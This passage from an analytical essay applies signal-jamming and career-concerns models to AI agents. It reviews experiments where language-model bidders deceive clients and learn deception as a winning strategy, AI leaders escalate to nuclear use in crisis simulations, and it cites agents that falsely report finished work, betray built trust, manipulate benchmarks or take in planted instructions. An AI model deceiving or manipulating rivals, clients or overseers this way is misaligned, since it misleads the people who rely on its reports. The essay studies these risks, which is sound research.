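In a third version of the experiment, agents were told to improve by being truthful, and some won even more. Gemini won every contract. But the auditor still found more than five deceptive claims in each of its sessions, compared with about 3.7 when agents revised their strategies without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as a sign that honesty takes more rhetorical effort, although they define it as a count of falsehoods. The agents in this version also still had permission to deceive, so the study has no group of honest agents for comparison.

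Ying and colleagues also found that strategies learned through deception carried over better to new contracts. Gemini and Qwen agents encouraged to deceive in one scenario won every contract in nine others, while Qwen agents encouraged to be honest won 67%. Nine scenarios is a small sample, and the honest group has the problem just described.

They describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once everyone used it, no rare alternative could spread. Testing that would require many agents that all revise their strategies, including a few honest ones. In this experiment, only one bidder revised its strategy, and it did so once.

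The client did not correct for any of this, and its instructions gave it little chance to. It had to judge from the transcript alone whether a bidder "explicitly promise[d]" to meet the requirements and sounded reliable. It never learned whether a winner had lied and had no memory of earlier contracts. Two human experts who judged 50 sessions by the same criteria agreed with it 96% of the time, so the weakness seems to lie in the criteria rather than in GPT-4o. A client who knew how often bidders lie would have given such promises little weight.

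### Messages, threats and war

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tests whether being able to talk makes agents more peaceful. Two agents repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Each agent did best by attacking a peaceful rival and worst by being attacked while it did nothing, and mutual peace was better than mutual war. The agents didn't know that the game would last at most ten periods. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games in every version, 320 games in total.

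The share of games that ended in war fell from 65% to 42.5% when the agents could write messages to each other. Chupilkin credits communication with building trust and reciprocity, but the timing doesn't fit that explanation well.

| | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 51 | 33 |
| War later | 1 | 1 |
| Peace throughout | 28 | 46 |

The difference in how often games with and without messages ended in war arose in the first period. The agents could not read each other's messages until the second, so no message could have prevented those early wars. Among the games that got past the first period, war was rare, later ending one in 29 without messages and one in 47 with them.

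Something the agents knew before any message arrived must therefore have reduced the number of wars. Perhaps each agent expected a rival who could talk to be more peaceful, or perhaps the additional instructions made the agents think about cooperation. The experiment can't separate these explanations. In either case, it shows that the agents' expectations of each other changed, but not that a message changed any agent's estimate.

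Messages cut the war rate by 45 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini, 40 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-5. Sonnet never went to war, with or without them. Adding a third agent raised the overall war rate to 81%. Telling two agents that the game would last exactly ten periods raised the rate to 100%, often because they reasoned backwards from the last period, in which nothing would deter an attack.

Only 21% of wars in the version with messages had two attackers, compared with 52% without messages. Chupilkin suggests that communication is especially good at preventing mutual first strikes, but the drop could also follow from there being fewer attacks overall. The number of agents that attacked fell from 79 to 41 out of 160, and two attacks are less likely to coincide when attacks are rarer.

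Agents could also have used the messages to deceive their rivals by promising peace and then attacking, but Chupilkin didn't count how often this happened. A false promise in the first period could not have worked, because the attack would have ended the game before the rival read the message.

The leaders in Payne's study made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude 34. Opponents de-escalated at nearly the same rate for both (27% and 29%), even though GPT-5.2 often failed to back up its threats. We can't tell whether the threats achieved anything without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. After nuclear-level moves in general, they did so 25% of the time.

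Payne reports two different figures of 95%. In 95% of games (20 out of 21), both sides made at least a nuclear signal, such as an announcement that they were considering nuclear weapons. Also in 95% of games, at least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use or higher. The higher levels include two that are threats, so the share of games in which nuclear weapons were actually used could be lower. The second figure counts games, not turns, and each model reached that level less often. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated lesser choices by GPT-5.2.

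No leader picked any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. An agent that never concedes can't pretend to be weak by making a concession, so these games provide limited evidence about feigned weakness.

### What the experiments leave out

The four experiments differ in what an agent could misrepresent and who judged it.

| | What an agent could misrepresent | Who judged it, and when |
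|---|---|---|
| Payne | Its next move, or whether an escalation was deliberate | Its opponent, after the move |
| Shi and colleagues | Its next move | The other four agents, before acting |
| Ying and colleagues | Its price, skills and speed | A client that could not check |
| Chupilkin | Its next move | Its opponent, one period later |

No agent in these experiments gave up anything to distort evidence about something it did not know itself. The agents gave up nothing by making statements, and they knew their own plans and prices. Ying and colleagues came closest to giving agents a hidden quality, but their bidders knew their own quality, as workers do in Spence's job market. Payne's countries could see how strong each other's forces were. Their resolve was uncertain, but the simulation never gave it a true value, so nobody can say whether a rival overestimated or underestimated it.

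The four experiments also did not measure the most important quantity in signal jamming, which is how much an observer subtracts from a signal because it expects manipulation. Researchers could measure it by asking a language model the questions that Koch, Morgenstern and Raab put to their firms. None of the experiments tested whether rivals would underestimate an agent that stopped manipulating.

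The newest model named by version in the four studies is Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so they give no direct evidence about models released since the summer. Extrapolating from older models is risky because the same model can keep its word in one game and break it almost every time in another. Chupilkin and Payne also found large differences between models under identical rules.

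## What the models predict for AI agents that keep manipulating each other

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by negotiating a price or placing an order. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect companies' agents to deal increasingly with other companies' agents, whose workings they can't inspect. Because these agents can judge each other only from outside, they have the same reason as Stein's manager to look better than they are.

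### How close existing research comes

Nobody seems to have published a signal-jamming model of AI agents. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, probably come closest. They imagine AI agents that compete for jobs. Clients can't see an agent's ability or how much effort (mostly computing power) it puts into a job, so they judge the agent by its record. The agent is also unsure of its own ability, which changes with training and experience.

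These are the ingredients of Holmström's model of drifting ability, and Zhang and colleagues cite him on reputation. They use these ingredients to argue that agents will need to judge themselves and their competitors well, but they don't work out how much effort agents would spend on looking able, or how much clients would subtract from the results they see to correct for that effort.

Other formal work studies different problems. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the sender has private information, so it is the same kind of model as Spence's job market. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that even an AI assistant that serves a person as well as possible must sometimes interfere with what the person sees, although it is not a rival of the person it misleads.

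Research on conflict between AI systems has concentrated on private information. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) starts from Fearon's argument that rational rivals may fight because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. It cites Fey and Ramsay's result that two sides unsure of each other's strength can be certain of a peaceful settlement only if war is destructive enough.

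Suppose the prize is worth 1, a strong side beats a weak one 80% of the time, and equals win half the time each. If each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong one expects to win 65% of the time. Since a weak side can pretend to be strong, a settlement that always works has to satisfy both sides as if both were strong. They can't each have 0.65, so such a settlement is possible only if war would reduce each side's payoff by at least 0.15.

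The calculation assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If each thought the other had only a 20% chance of being strong, a strong side would expect to win 74% of the time, and war would have to reduce each side's payoff by at least 0.24. Clifton lists the need for such agreement as a potential problem. He also points out that AI systems lack the credible signals that evolution gave people, such as visible anger.

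Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that bargaining failures of this kind come from incentives rather than a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not remove them. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, argue that AI systems with broadly human abilities might still get into conflicts they would rather avoid. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, thinks information failures are especially likely between AI systems and people, because people find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to interpret how they work, and because the two sides analyse information differently.

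In 2026, researchers turned to managing these risks. Reid and colleagues describe negotiating agents that falsely claim to have finished a job, or that build trust and then betray it when the stakes are highest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines multi-agent risk to include conflict and a lack of shared information and trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists stability among many agents as one of ten principles for managing agents, but describes multi-agent systems as an area of ongoing research.

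Most of this literature is about agents that hide what they know, so it concerns signalling rather than signal jamming. Hammond and colleagues come closer to signal jamming when they list the effort agents put into deception, and into countering it, among the drawbacks of unequal information. They also describe an experiment by Shearer and colleagues in which a trading agent learned by trial and error to manipulate a financial benchmark. Its designers had trained it only to make a profit, so agents may discover manipulation without anyone suggesting it.

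The five predictions below are therefore inferences from models of managers, workers, firms and governments. They apply to AI agents only to the extent that the models' assumptions hold for those agents.

### Manipulation that persists without a gain

Suppose two delivery companies each let an AI agent set prices and plan routes, and the agents keep negotiating over which company serves which district. If the talks fail, a price war will follow, and nobody, including the agents, knows for certain which agent would do better in it. Each month both companies publish the results of a trial day. An agent can secretly put far more computing power into the trial than it could sustain in normal operation, which improves the result without improving its chances in a price war.

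If both agents know what a better estimate is worth and what computing power costs, each should keep inflating its trials and neither should gain. With the same stakes, weight and costs as the two armies, each would spend 12.5 a month to keep its rival from underrating it. These predictions assume that k and c are common knowledge, that each agent responds in proportion to its estimate of the other, and that neither can see the other's computing power.

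An experimenter could test the prediction by giving each agent a random hidden strength, selling it improvements to its displayed score, and telling everybody the prices. The prediction would be wrong if rivals still overrated the agents on average after many rounds, or if an agent that secretly bought no improvements lost nothing.

How long the manipulation lasts depends on whether the agents change. If an agent's strength is fixed, its rival learns less from each new trial than from the last, and manipulation fades, as it does in Holmström's model when a worker gains experience. But developers often update AI models, and each update gives rivals something new to learn, so the manipulation can continue.

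Suppose a new version of the agent comes out after every 20 trials and changes its strength by a random amount whose variance equals that of the luck in one trial. Its rival gives a weight of 0.51 to the first trial after a release and 0.05 to the twentieth. With stakes of 10 and c = 1, an agent that cares only about the estimate straight after each trial inflates the first result by 5.1 and the twentieth by 0.5. The resources it uses for this drop from 13 to 0.1, then jump back to 13 with the next version. An agent that looks further ahead concentrates these resources even more on the first trials, because they affect every later estimate.

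The manipulation can continue even if the agent never changes, as long as its rival can't rule out a change. A company can replace the model behind its agent or rewrite the agent's instructions without telling anyone. A rival that suspects unannounced changes has to keep paying attention to new trials, so the agent has to keep inflating its results in them.

This prediction would lose support if agents inflated their hundredth trial as much as their first even though everyone knew they hadn't changed. It would also lose support if manipulation died out among agents whose developers kept updating them and whose rivals knew about the updates.

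### What happens as manipulation gets cheaper

In the simplest model, the total cost of manipulation is k²λ²/(2c). If computing power becomes ten times cheaper, each agent inflates its trials ten times as much and spends ten times as much overall.

Agents can't keep manipulating each other for ever, because once manipulation takes no effort and carries no penalty, their signals convey no information. *Sequential Binary Hypothesis Testing with Competing Agents under Information Asymmetry* (2025) finds that when two competing agents exchange reports about which of two hypotheses is true, each does best by sending its real belief or the opposite with equal probability, so the other learns nothing from the report.

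Between these extremes, the outcome depends on whether all agents manipulate equally well. In the earlier example, gaming ability averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, stakes are 2, and the prior and noise variances are 1. Suppose the effort that manipulation takes then falls by the same factor for everyone.

| Manipulation is cheaper by a factor of | Weight | Residual uncertainty | Average waste per agent | Waste if all agents were alike |
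|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 500 |

If the agents are alike, waste keeps growing as manipulation gets easier. If they differ, easier manipulation has the same effect as the higher stakes in the earlier example, and rivals give the trials less and less weight. Waste peaks when manipulation is between five and six times easier than at the start, then falls. In the last row, the agents waste little, but they also learn almost nothing from each other's trials.

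Reducing the resources that manipulation takes therefore raises total waste only if the agents are similar or the reduction so far has been small. This prediction would be wrong if agents that everyone knew to be alike used fewer resources in total as manipulation got easier. The prediction about messages that take no resources to send assumes that the two sides' interests are opposed and that neither is credulous. It would be wrong if a rival kept acting on such messages after learning that many were false. The client in Ying and colleagues' bidding experiment acted on such messages, but it never found out which were false.

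### Hidden prompts, goals and tools

An agent follows a prompt, the written instructions from its operator, which rivals rarely see. One delivery agent may be told to win districts at almost any price and another to avoid price wars, so they gain different amounts from looking strong. Rivals' estimates of an agent's strength should then stay right on average but become less accurate, as investors' estimates do when investors don't know managers' motives.

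Hidden tools can make agents manipulate more. If some agents secretly have software that makes them better at price wars, rivals are less sure of an agent's strength before they see its trial, so they put more weight on the trial. Suppose the prior variance triples from 1 to 3 while the noise variance stays at 1. The weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so each agent inflates its trials 50% more and spends 2.25 times as much. Hidden motives instead lower the weight and the average manipulation. Both kinds of secrecy leave rivals less sure of an agent's strength after the trial.

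Rivals' estimates stay unbiased only if rivals know how much agents manipulate on average, though they don't need to know which agents manipulate most. If stakes averaged 2 with a variance of 1 but rivals thought the average was 1, they would subtract half of what they should and overrate every agent by about 0.2. An experiment could separate not knowing which agents manipulate most from being wrong about the average by hiding the agents' prompts while telling rivals how prompts vary. The prediction would fail if rivals still overrated the manipulators on average, or if hiding the prompts didn't make their estimates less accurate.

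The closest evidence on whether such uncertainty changes behaviour comes from people. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes war games the institute ran in 2023 with 29 national security professionals. One group received an estimate of a rival state's AI capabilities and the other did not. The two groups' strategies in the opening crisis did not differ significantly, although the group without the estimate tried more diplomacy. With 29 players, only a large difference would have been detectable. The organisers also fixed the rival's moves in advance, so the games could not show how two uncertain sides would manipulate each other.

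### The agent trained to be honest

Rivals that expect exaggeration will underrate an agent that doesn't exaggerate, by the weight times the correction. In the armies' example this was 2.5, which can matter a lot when a rival is looking for weak opponents. Suppose strength averages 100 with a variance of 100, luck in a trial has the same variance, and rivals expect inflation of 5. A rival that starts a price war whenever its estimate falls below 95 will attack 24% of the agents that exaggerate as expected and 36% of the honest ones, although both groups are equally strong.

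This prediction assumes that rivals prefer weak opponents and can't tell which agents are honest. The second assumption may fail for AI agents because thousands of them may run on the same model, so a rival could learn that model's habits from other copies. But an operator's instructions can change those habits. The bidders in Ying and colleagues' experiment made nearly a third more deceptive claims when their instructions allowed deception.

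Training an agent not to lie may still leave it free to inflate its trial results, because putting extra computing power into a trial day involves no false statement. The agent would bear the full disadvantage of honesty only if its developers also trained it to avoid misleading conduct.

The models predict that rivals will underrate an honest agent among exaggerators and so challenge it more often. An experimenter could test this by putting one honest agent in such a group without labelling it. If rivals with long experience of the group judged its strength correctly, the prediction would be wrong. If they underrated it but challenged it no more often than they challenged the exaggerators, only the part about challenges would be wrong.

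### Before rivals have learned the right correction

All five predictions describe agents that already know how much to subtract. New agents have to learn this, which may take a long time. If each price war reveals how strong an agent really was, its rival can compare that with the trial result. The difference is inflation plus luck, and luck has a standard deviation of 10, so the rival needs about 100 comparisons to estimate the average inflation to within about 1. In the simplest model, that average doesn't change as the rival learns, because an agent's best level of inflation doesn't depend on how much its rival subtracts.

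Some mistakes made in the meantime last longer than others. Suppose an agent warns its rival to leave a district or face a price war. Leaving costs the rival 3 and a price war costs it 10, so it should leave if it thinks at least 30% of such warnings are genuine.

A rival that corrects too little might believe that 60% of warnings are genuine when only 10% are. It leaves every time and loses 3, although it would lose only 1 on average by ignoring the warnings. Since it never calls a bluff, it never sees evidence that it is wrong. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. *Causal Mirage Equilibrium in Agentic Machine Intelligence* (2026) explains that in such an equilibrium, players' beliefs match everything they observe but may be arbitrary about moves that nobody makes.

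A rival that corrects too much might believe that 20% of warnings are genuine when 60% are. It ignores them and loses 6 per warning on average instead of 3, but it learns from the price wars that follow. If its belief is as firm as if it had seen 50 warnings, 10 of them genuine, it will need to see about 17 more before it starts to take warnings seriously. By then it will have lost about 50 more than necessary. Over-correction is therefore easier to unlearn, as long as the rival survives the price wars. Firms may survive them, but nuclear powers can't learn about each other's warnings this way.

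Players in the CSIS war games worried about AI-assisted warning systems that couldn't tell a show of resolve from a deliberate escalation. CSIS argued that such systems were more likely to underestimate the risk of war. Because wars are rare, an algorithm that learned from past data would tend to treat war as improbable. It would be unlikely to raise false alarms, but it might also dismiss a real warning.

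### Whether AI agents would correct better than people

Copies of one model have an obvious advantage. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same base model may find it easier to reason about one another. Suppose an agent's rival can predict a share ρ of any change in its inflation, perhaps by asking what it would do itself. Inflation then shifts the rival's estimate by only λ(1 − ρ) per unit, and the agent's best choice falls to

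a* = kλ(1 − ρ)/c

With the figures used for the armies and ρ = 0.8, inflation falls from 5 to 1 and its cost from 12.5 to 0.5. An agent that stopped inflating would lose little, because its rival would largely foresee the change. But this would work only if the copies had similar prompts, and they would also share weaknesses, so a trick that fooled one would probably fool the rest.

Long records help only if they stay attached to the agent. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) considers agents that can destroy a good reputation for a quick profit and return under a new identity. Suppose an agent's reputation is worth 20 in future business, cheating brings in 15 now, and a newcomer can expect business worth 12. Cheating and starting again yields 27, so reputation restrains the agent only if a new identity costs more than 7. A new identity also erases what rivals had learned about the agent, so they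 again give its first trials a high weight, and it has more reason to inflate them.

Even a lasting record may curb some kinds of misconduct but not others. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied AI agents acting as experts who know what treatment a customer needs when the customer doesn't. Among experts that valued efficiency, reputation reduced under-treatment and overcharging but increased over-treatment. Perhaps customers can more easily tell that a problem persists than that a treatment was unnecessary.

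Fast repetition lets agents make their 100 comparisons in an afternoon, if the truth comes out each time, but it doesn't make them manipulate less. In Holmström's model with slowly drifting ability, effort settles at 0.46 when the discount factor is 0.9 per period. Agents that meet every few minutes hardly care whether a gain comes now or at the next meeting, so their discount factor is close to 1. At 0.999, effort settles at 0.99, almost the highest level possible.

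Unfamiliar rivals are a bigger problem for AI agents than for most people, who tend to deal with the same firms or governments for years. Hammond and colleagues note that models of persuasion usually assume the receiver knows how the sender behaves, which may be impossible when the sender is an AI system that the receiver can't look inside. They add that differences in the size of models may make deception easier. Reid and colleagues go further for agents on the open internet, advising them to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems, because an adversary can easily fake trustworthy behaviour. This is sensible for security, but it makes observers over-correct, and much of the harm will fall on honest newcomers.

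New versions also disrupt the observer. When a developer replaces the model behind an agent that has learned how much to subtract from a rival's trial results, the agent may lose that skill, and the new model may read the same notes differently.

Susceptibility to text is probably AI agents' worst weakness. Reid and colleagues describe language models as sensitive to small changes in wording, and they cite a study that found 506 attempts to plant instructions for AI readers within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A successful attempt changes how the observer judges the evidence rather than the evidence itself, so correcting the signal can't undo it. People fall for persuasion too, but hidden text on a web page rarely takes over their judgement.

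The advantages of AI agents therefore matter most where they meet the same rivals often and soon learn the truth, as in routine purchasing. In a serious conflict, rivals seldom find out each other's strength or resolve. AI agents have no clear reason to correct for manipulation better than people do in such conflicts, and several reasons to do worse.

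## What reduces the wasted effort

Manipulation continues even when observers correct for it perfectly, as Stein's investors do. Reducing the waste requires changing what the manipulators gain or lose. In the simplest model each agent spends k²λ²/(2c), which falls if the stakes k or the weight λ fall, or if c rises. The two armies had stakes of 10, a weight of 0.5 and a c of 1, and each spent 12.5 on rehearsing. Halving either the stakes or the weight would cut this to about 3.1, and doubling c would cut it to 6.25. Inspection works differently, because it exposes the manipulation.

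### Lowering the stakes

Spending rises with the square of the stakes, so total spending is higher when many decisions depend on one result. Suppose one exercise settles ten border disputes, each of which adds 1 to the stakes. Each army spends 12.5 on rehearsing. If ten separate exercises settle one dispute each, and no result affects opinions about the other disputes, each army spends 0.125 per exercise, or 1.25 in all.

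Cutting the stakes is harder when they also motivate useful work. Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian (2007), in *Incentives in Markets, Firms, and Governments*, model this problem with teachers. Parents want their children to learn but see only test scores. A teacher can raise scores through good effort, which teaches the child something, or through bad effort, such as cramming for the test. Parents judge her ability by the scores and pay her accordingly the next year, so she is like Holmström's worker but with two ways to raise the signal.

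A bigger reward for high scores produces more of both kinds of effort, so parents can't buy good effort without getting bad effort too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that good effort of g raises both learning and the score by 2√g, while bad effort of b raises only the score, by 2√b. If each extra point is worth 0.8 to the teacher in later pay, she chooses 0.64 of each kind. The child learns 1.6 more than without any effort and the teacher's total effort is 1.28, so the net benefit, learning minus effort, is 0.32. If an extra point is worth only 0.4, she chooses 0.16 of each. The child learns 0.8 more and her total effort is 0.32, so the net benefit rises to 0.48. The highest net benefit that any reward can produce in this example is 0.50.

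A school can halve the reward by having two teachers share two pupils and publishing only the average score. One teacher's extra point then raises the average by half a point. Larger teams weaken the incentive further.

This stops working if the school's owner knows which teacher raised the average. The school earns more when its average rises, so the owner gains by secretly rewarding the teacher responsible. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if insiders can see individual scores exactly, teachers have the same incentives as if they worked alone. If insiders see the scores only roughly, a large enough team may still help.

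Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that governments run schools and pension funds partly because governments find it easier to keep incentives weak. Voters have fewer rival schools to compare with the government's, so they can't easily tell good teaching from an easy test, and elections depend on much else besides test scores. The paper doesn't offer this as a complete theory of what governments do. Two armies can't easily use this remedy, because they have no common employer who could reward them less for looking strong.

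### Committing to a weaker response

An observer can promise to give a signal less weight than it will later want to. If everyone knows the stakes, the observer gives up some accuracy by doing this. Suppose each army promised to give the other's exercise a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.5. Each would rehearse by 4 and spend 8, which is 36% less, while the residual uncertainty would rise only from 50 to 52. The loss is small because 0.5 is the weight that minimises the error, and small departures from a minimum make little difference.

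When observers don't know each manipulator's stakes, promising to rely less on the manipulable data can improve their accuracy. Frankel and Kartik proved this for an observer whose data become less informative the more it relies on them.

Suppose one bank sets the terms of loans to many companies according to their reported earnings. As in the earlier case, the prior variance, the noise variance and c are all 1, and managers' stakes average 2 with a variance of 4. If managers expect the bank to use a weight of w, each adds w times her own stakes to her report. The bank subtracts the average manipulation, and the variance of its remaining error is

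(1 − w)² + w² + 4w⁴

The term (1 − w)² comes from real differences between companies that the bank ignores, w² from luck that it mistakes for quality, and 4w⁴ from differences in manipulation. The manipulation term grows quickly because a higher weight makes managers manipulate more and makes the bank respond more to the manipulation.

In equilibrium, the bank takes the managers' behaviour as given and chooses a weight of 0.385. If the bank can commit to a weight in advance, it also considers how managers will react, and its best weight is 0.341.

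| | Equilibrium | Bank keeps its promise | Bank breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight managers expect | 0.385 | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Weight the bank uses | 0.385 | 0.341 | 0.406 |
| Residual uncertainty | 0.615 | 0.605 | 0.594 |
| Average cost of manipulation | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The promise makes the reports more informative, which would lower the bank's uncertainty by 0.020 if it used them fully. Because the bank uses them less than fully, it loses about half of this gain. The improvement in accuracy is tiny, but managers spend 22% less on manipulation. If the bank went further and committed to a weight of 0.295, it would know as much as in equilibrium, and managers would spend 41% less.

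The last column shows why the promise is hard to keep. By the time the reports arrive, managers have already chosen how much to manipulate. Because the reports contain less manipulation than usual, the bank would now like to trust them even more than it does in equilibrium. If managers expect this, they manipulate more, and the weight returns to 0.385. The bank does worse with a promise that managers don't believe than with no promise, since its uncertainty would be 0.620 if they manipulated as they do in equilibrium and it still used a weight of 0.341.

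The bank example includes ordinary luck, which commitment cannot reduce. Frankel and Kartik's own example has no luck, and the weight falls from 0.68 in equilibrium to 0.59 under commitment. By their formula, this reduces the observer's error by 9%, compared with less than 2% for the bank. Commitment improves accuracy most when error comes mainly from differences in manipulation rather than luck.

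Giving less weight to features that are easy to manipulate works better for a large observer than for a small one. Websites adjust to how Google ranks them, so Google can reduce manipulation by responding less to those features. A small college among many has little influence on how much applicants prepare for a test. If it gave the test less weight, it would misjudge its applicants and gain almost nothing. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect admissions to be less accurate where more colleges compete, and they see a possible role for government.

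The advice reverses if the observer wants to learn about skill at manipulation or wants people to make the effort. In one version of the model, the observer should respond *more* than in equilibrium once skill at manipulation makes up more than about 38% of what it wants to know.

An army is often the main observer of its neighbour's exercises, so its response affects how much the neighbour rehearses. But most of the benefit goes to the neighbour, which saves 4.5 in the example above, while the army that makes the promise learns slightly less. Both would probably gain if both kept such promises. After each exercise, though, either would do better by going back to a weight of 0.5, so the arrangement has the same weakness as a promise not to rehearse. The two delivery companies would have the same problem, since neither could check what weight the other had written into its agent's instructions.

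### Choosing what observers see

Observers can't credibly promise to ignore evidence they have, but whoever publishes the results can sometimes keep it from them. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, found that a worker's effort can rise or fall when the market learns more about her.

Suppose a neutral umpire watches both armies' exercises and decides what to publish. The table applies the results to the armies, whose strength and luck each have a variance of 100.

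| What the umpire publishes | Rehearsal | Cost to each army | Residual uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result | 5.0 | 12.5 | 50 |
| The result and a separate measure of strength | 3.3 | 5.6 | 33 |
| The result and a weather report | 6.7 | 22.2 | 33 |
| Only whether the result was above average | 3.2 | 5.1 | 68 |

The separate measure, such as the army's record in past wars, is as imprecise as the exercise, but rehearsing can't change it. Observers rely partly on this record, so they give the exercise a weight of only a third, and armies rehearse less. The weather report explains half of the variance in luck, so observers can read more into the exercise. The weight rises to two-thirds, and armies rehearse more. Observers end up equally well informed in both cases, but armies spend four times as much on rehearsal when the extra information is about luck.

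If the umpire reveals only whether a result was above average, armies rehearse less because a little more rehearsal seldom lifts a result from below average to above it. But this leaves observers much more uncertain. Dewatripont and colleagues show that with bell-shaped distributions, blurring a result in any way weakens the incentive to improve it.

With other distributions, blurring can strengthen the incentive. In their example, a student's talent is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 5, and effort raises her grade by 1. Suppose effort costs her 0.5 and employers pay her what they think her talent is. If they see exact grades and expect no effort, working helps only a student with a talent of 0, who passes for a 1. The average gain is a third, which is less than the cost, so students don't work. Now suppose employers learn only whether the grade was at least 1. If all students work, they all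 pass and earn 2, the average talent. A student who doesn't work saves 0.5, but she fails a third of the time and then earns nothing. She loses 0.67 on average, so students work.

Publication can also discourage useful work. Dewatripont and colleagues consider a worker whose machine wears out faster the harder she works. If employers see only the state of the machine and read it as a sign of her talent, she will work less to keep it in good condition.

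Ratings combine many results over time, so their designer has more to choose. In *Motivational Ratings*, Hörner and Lambert (2021) found the rating that would make a worker with career concerns try hardest. It is a weighted sum of her past results, and trying harder today can lower some of her later ratings. An earlier version of the paper describes it as the sum of two parts, one based on the rater's beliefs about the worker and the other on the worker's own preferences, so it is not simply the rater's best estimate.

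An employer whose workers produce something may want as much effort as possible, but where the effort is waste, a designer can time the information to reduce it. Frankel and Kartik cite a model by Bonatti and Cisternas in which firms set prices using a score of each consumer's past purchases. Firms learn more when the score gives recent purchases less weight than a best estimate would, because consumers then have less reason to distort what they buy.

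All of this depends on someone controlling what observers learn. An army with good spies would see its neighbour's exercise whatever the umpire published. A separate measure of strength also helps only while armies can't influence it, and they will try to once a lot depends on it.

### Making manipulation harder

Making manipulation harder (a higher c) reduces the wasted effort whether or not observers know the stakes. Frankel and Kartik found that an observer who can commit to the best weight to put on the signal also judges more accurately when manipulation is harder.

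The waste falls further if the extra cost is a fine, because a fine transfers money without using anything up. If an army has to pay a fine equal to whatever it spends on rehearsing, it rehearses by 2.5 instead of 5, spends 3.1 on rehearsal and pays another 3.1 in fines. Doubling c by making rehearsal more difficult would have used up the full 6.25.

An authority can fine only the manipulation it can see, so manipulators may switch to kinds it can't. The financial executives in Graham and colleagues' survey said they would rather give up economic value than adjust their accounts within the rules. Cancelling a profitable project damages the company, whereas an accounting adjustment may do it little harm. Stricter accounting rules could therefore increase the waste even if they made manipulation harder overall.

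Observers can respond by relying on whatever is hardest to change. Frankel and Kartik suggest that if the length of a borrower's credit history is harder to manipulate than how much of her available credit she is using now, credit scores should put relatively more weight on the history and less on current use.

### Inspection

An army would gain nothing by rehearsing if its neighbour's inspectors could see how much it had rehearsed. Even imperfect inspection reduces the waste. If inspectors notice half of any extra rehearsal, armies rehearse by 2.5 and spend 3.1, a quarter of what they spent before. An army could gain from being inspected even if its neighbour refused inspection in return, so it is puzzling that rivals don't invite each other's inspectors in.

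Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask a similar question about weapons. Two states could both save money by agreeing not to arm, and each could prove that it was complying by letting the other inspect it. Coe and Vaynman argue that the inspections prevent such agreements, because inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating, but enough inspection would remove that fear.

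In their model, state B may arm in secret, and state A can offer it concessions for not doing so. Suppose that in any period a secret programme has a 10% chance of success, that success is worth 10 more to B than getting caught, and that the attempt costs 0.2. Cheating for one period is then worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.2 = 0.8 to B. If an agreement saves the two states 2 in total, then 2 is the most that A can offer B for complying. (The example ignores discounting and assumes that A would attack if there were no agreement.)

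B loses its reward if A detects the programme early or if the programme succeeds, because A can't miss a success. If A detects a programme 10% of the time without inspectors, B loses the reward 19% of the time. Its average loss is at most 0.38, so it cheats and no agreement is possible. If inspectors raise the detection rate to 50%, B loses the reward 55% of the time. A reward of about 1.45 is then enough to keep B honest, which leaves A with 0.55 of the savings.

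But the inspectors also learn where B is weak. If that knowledge adds more than 0.55 to what A would gain by attacking, A does better by breaking the agreement, and B has a good reason to keep the inspectors out. Closer inspection makes B less tempted to cheat but can make A more tempted to attack, and sometimes no level of inspection satisfies both states.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it had no banned weapons to hide, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that it feared would expose its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to be sure Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which governments could count through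 ordinary espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that these three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Fear of inspection may not have caused all of that arming, since states may have had other reasons to refuse an agreement. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make agreement possible. States that had relied on informal understandings then hedge by accepting light monitoring, while states that had expected to be deceived take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

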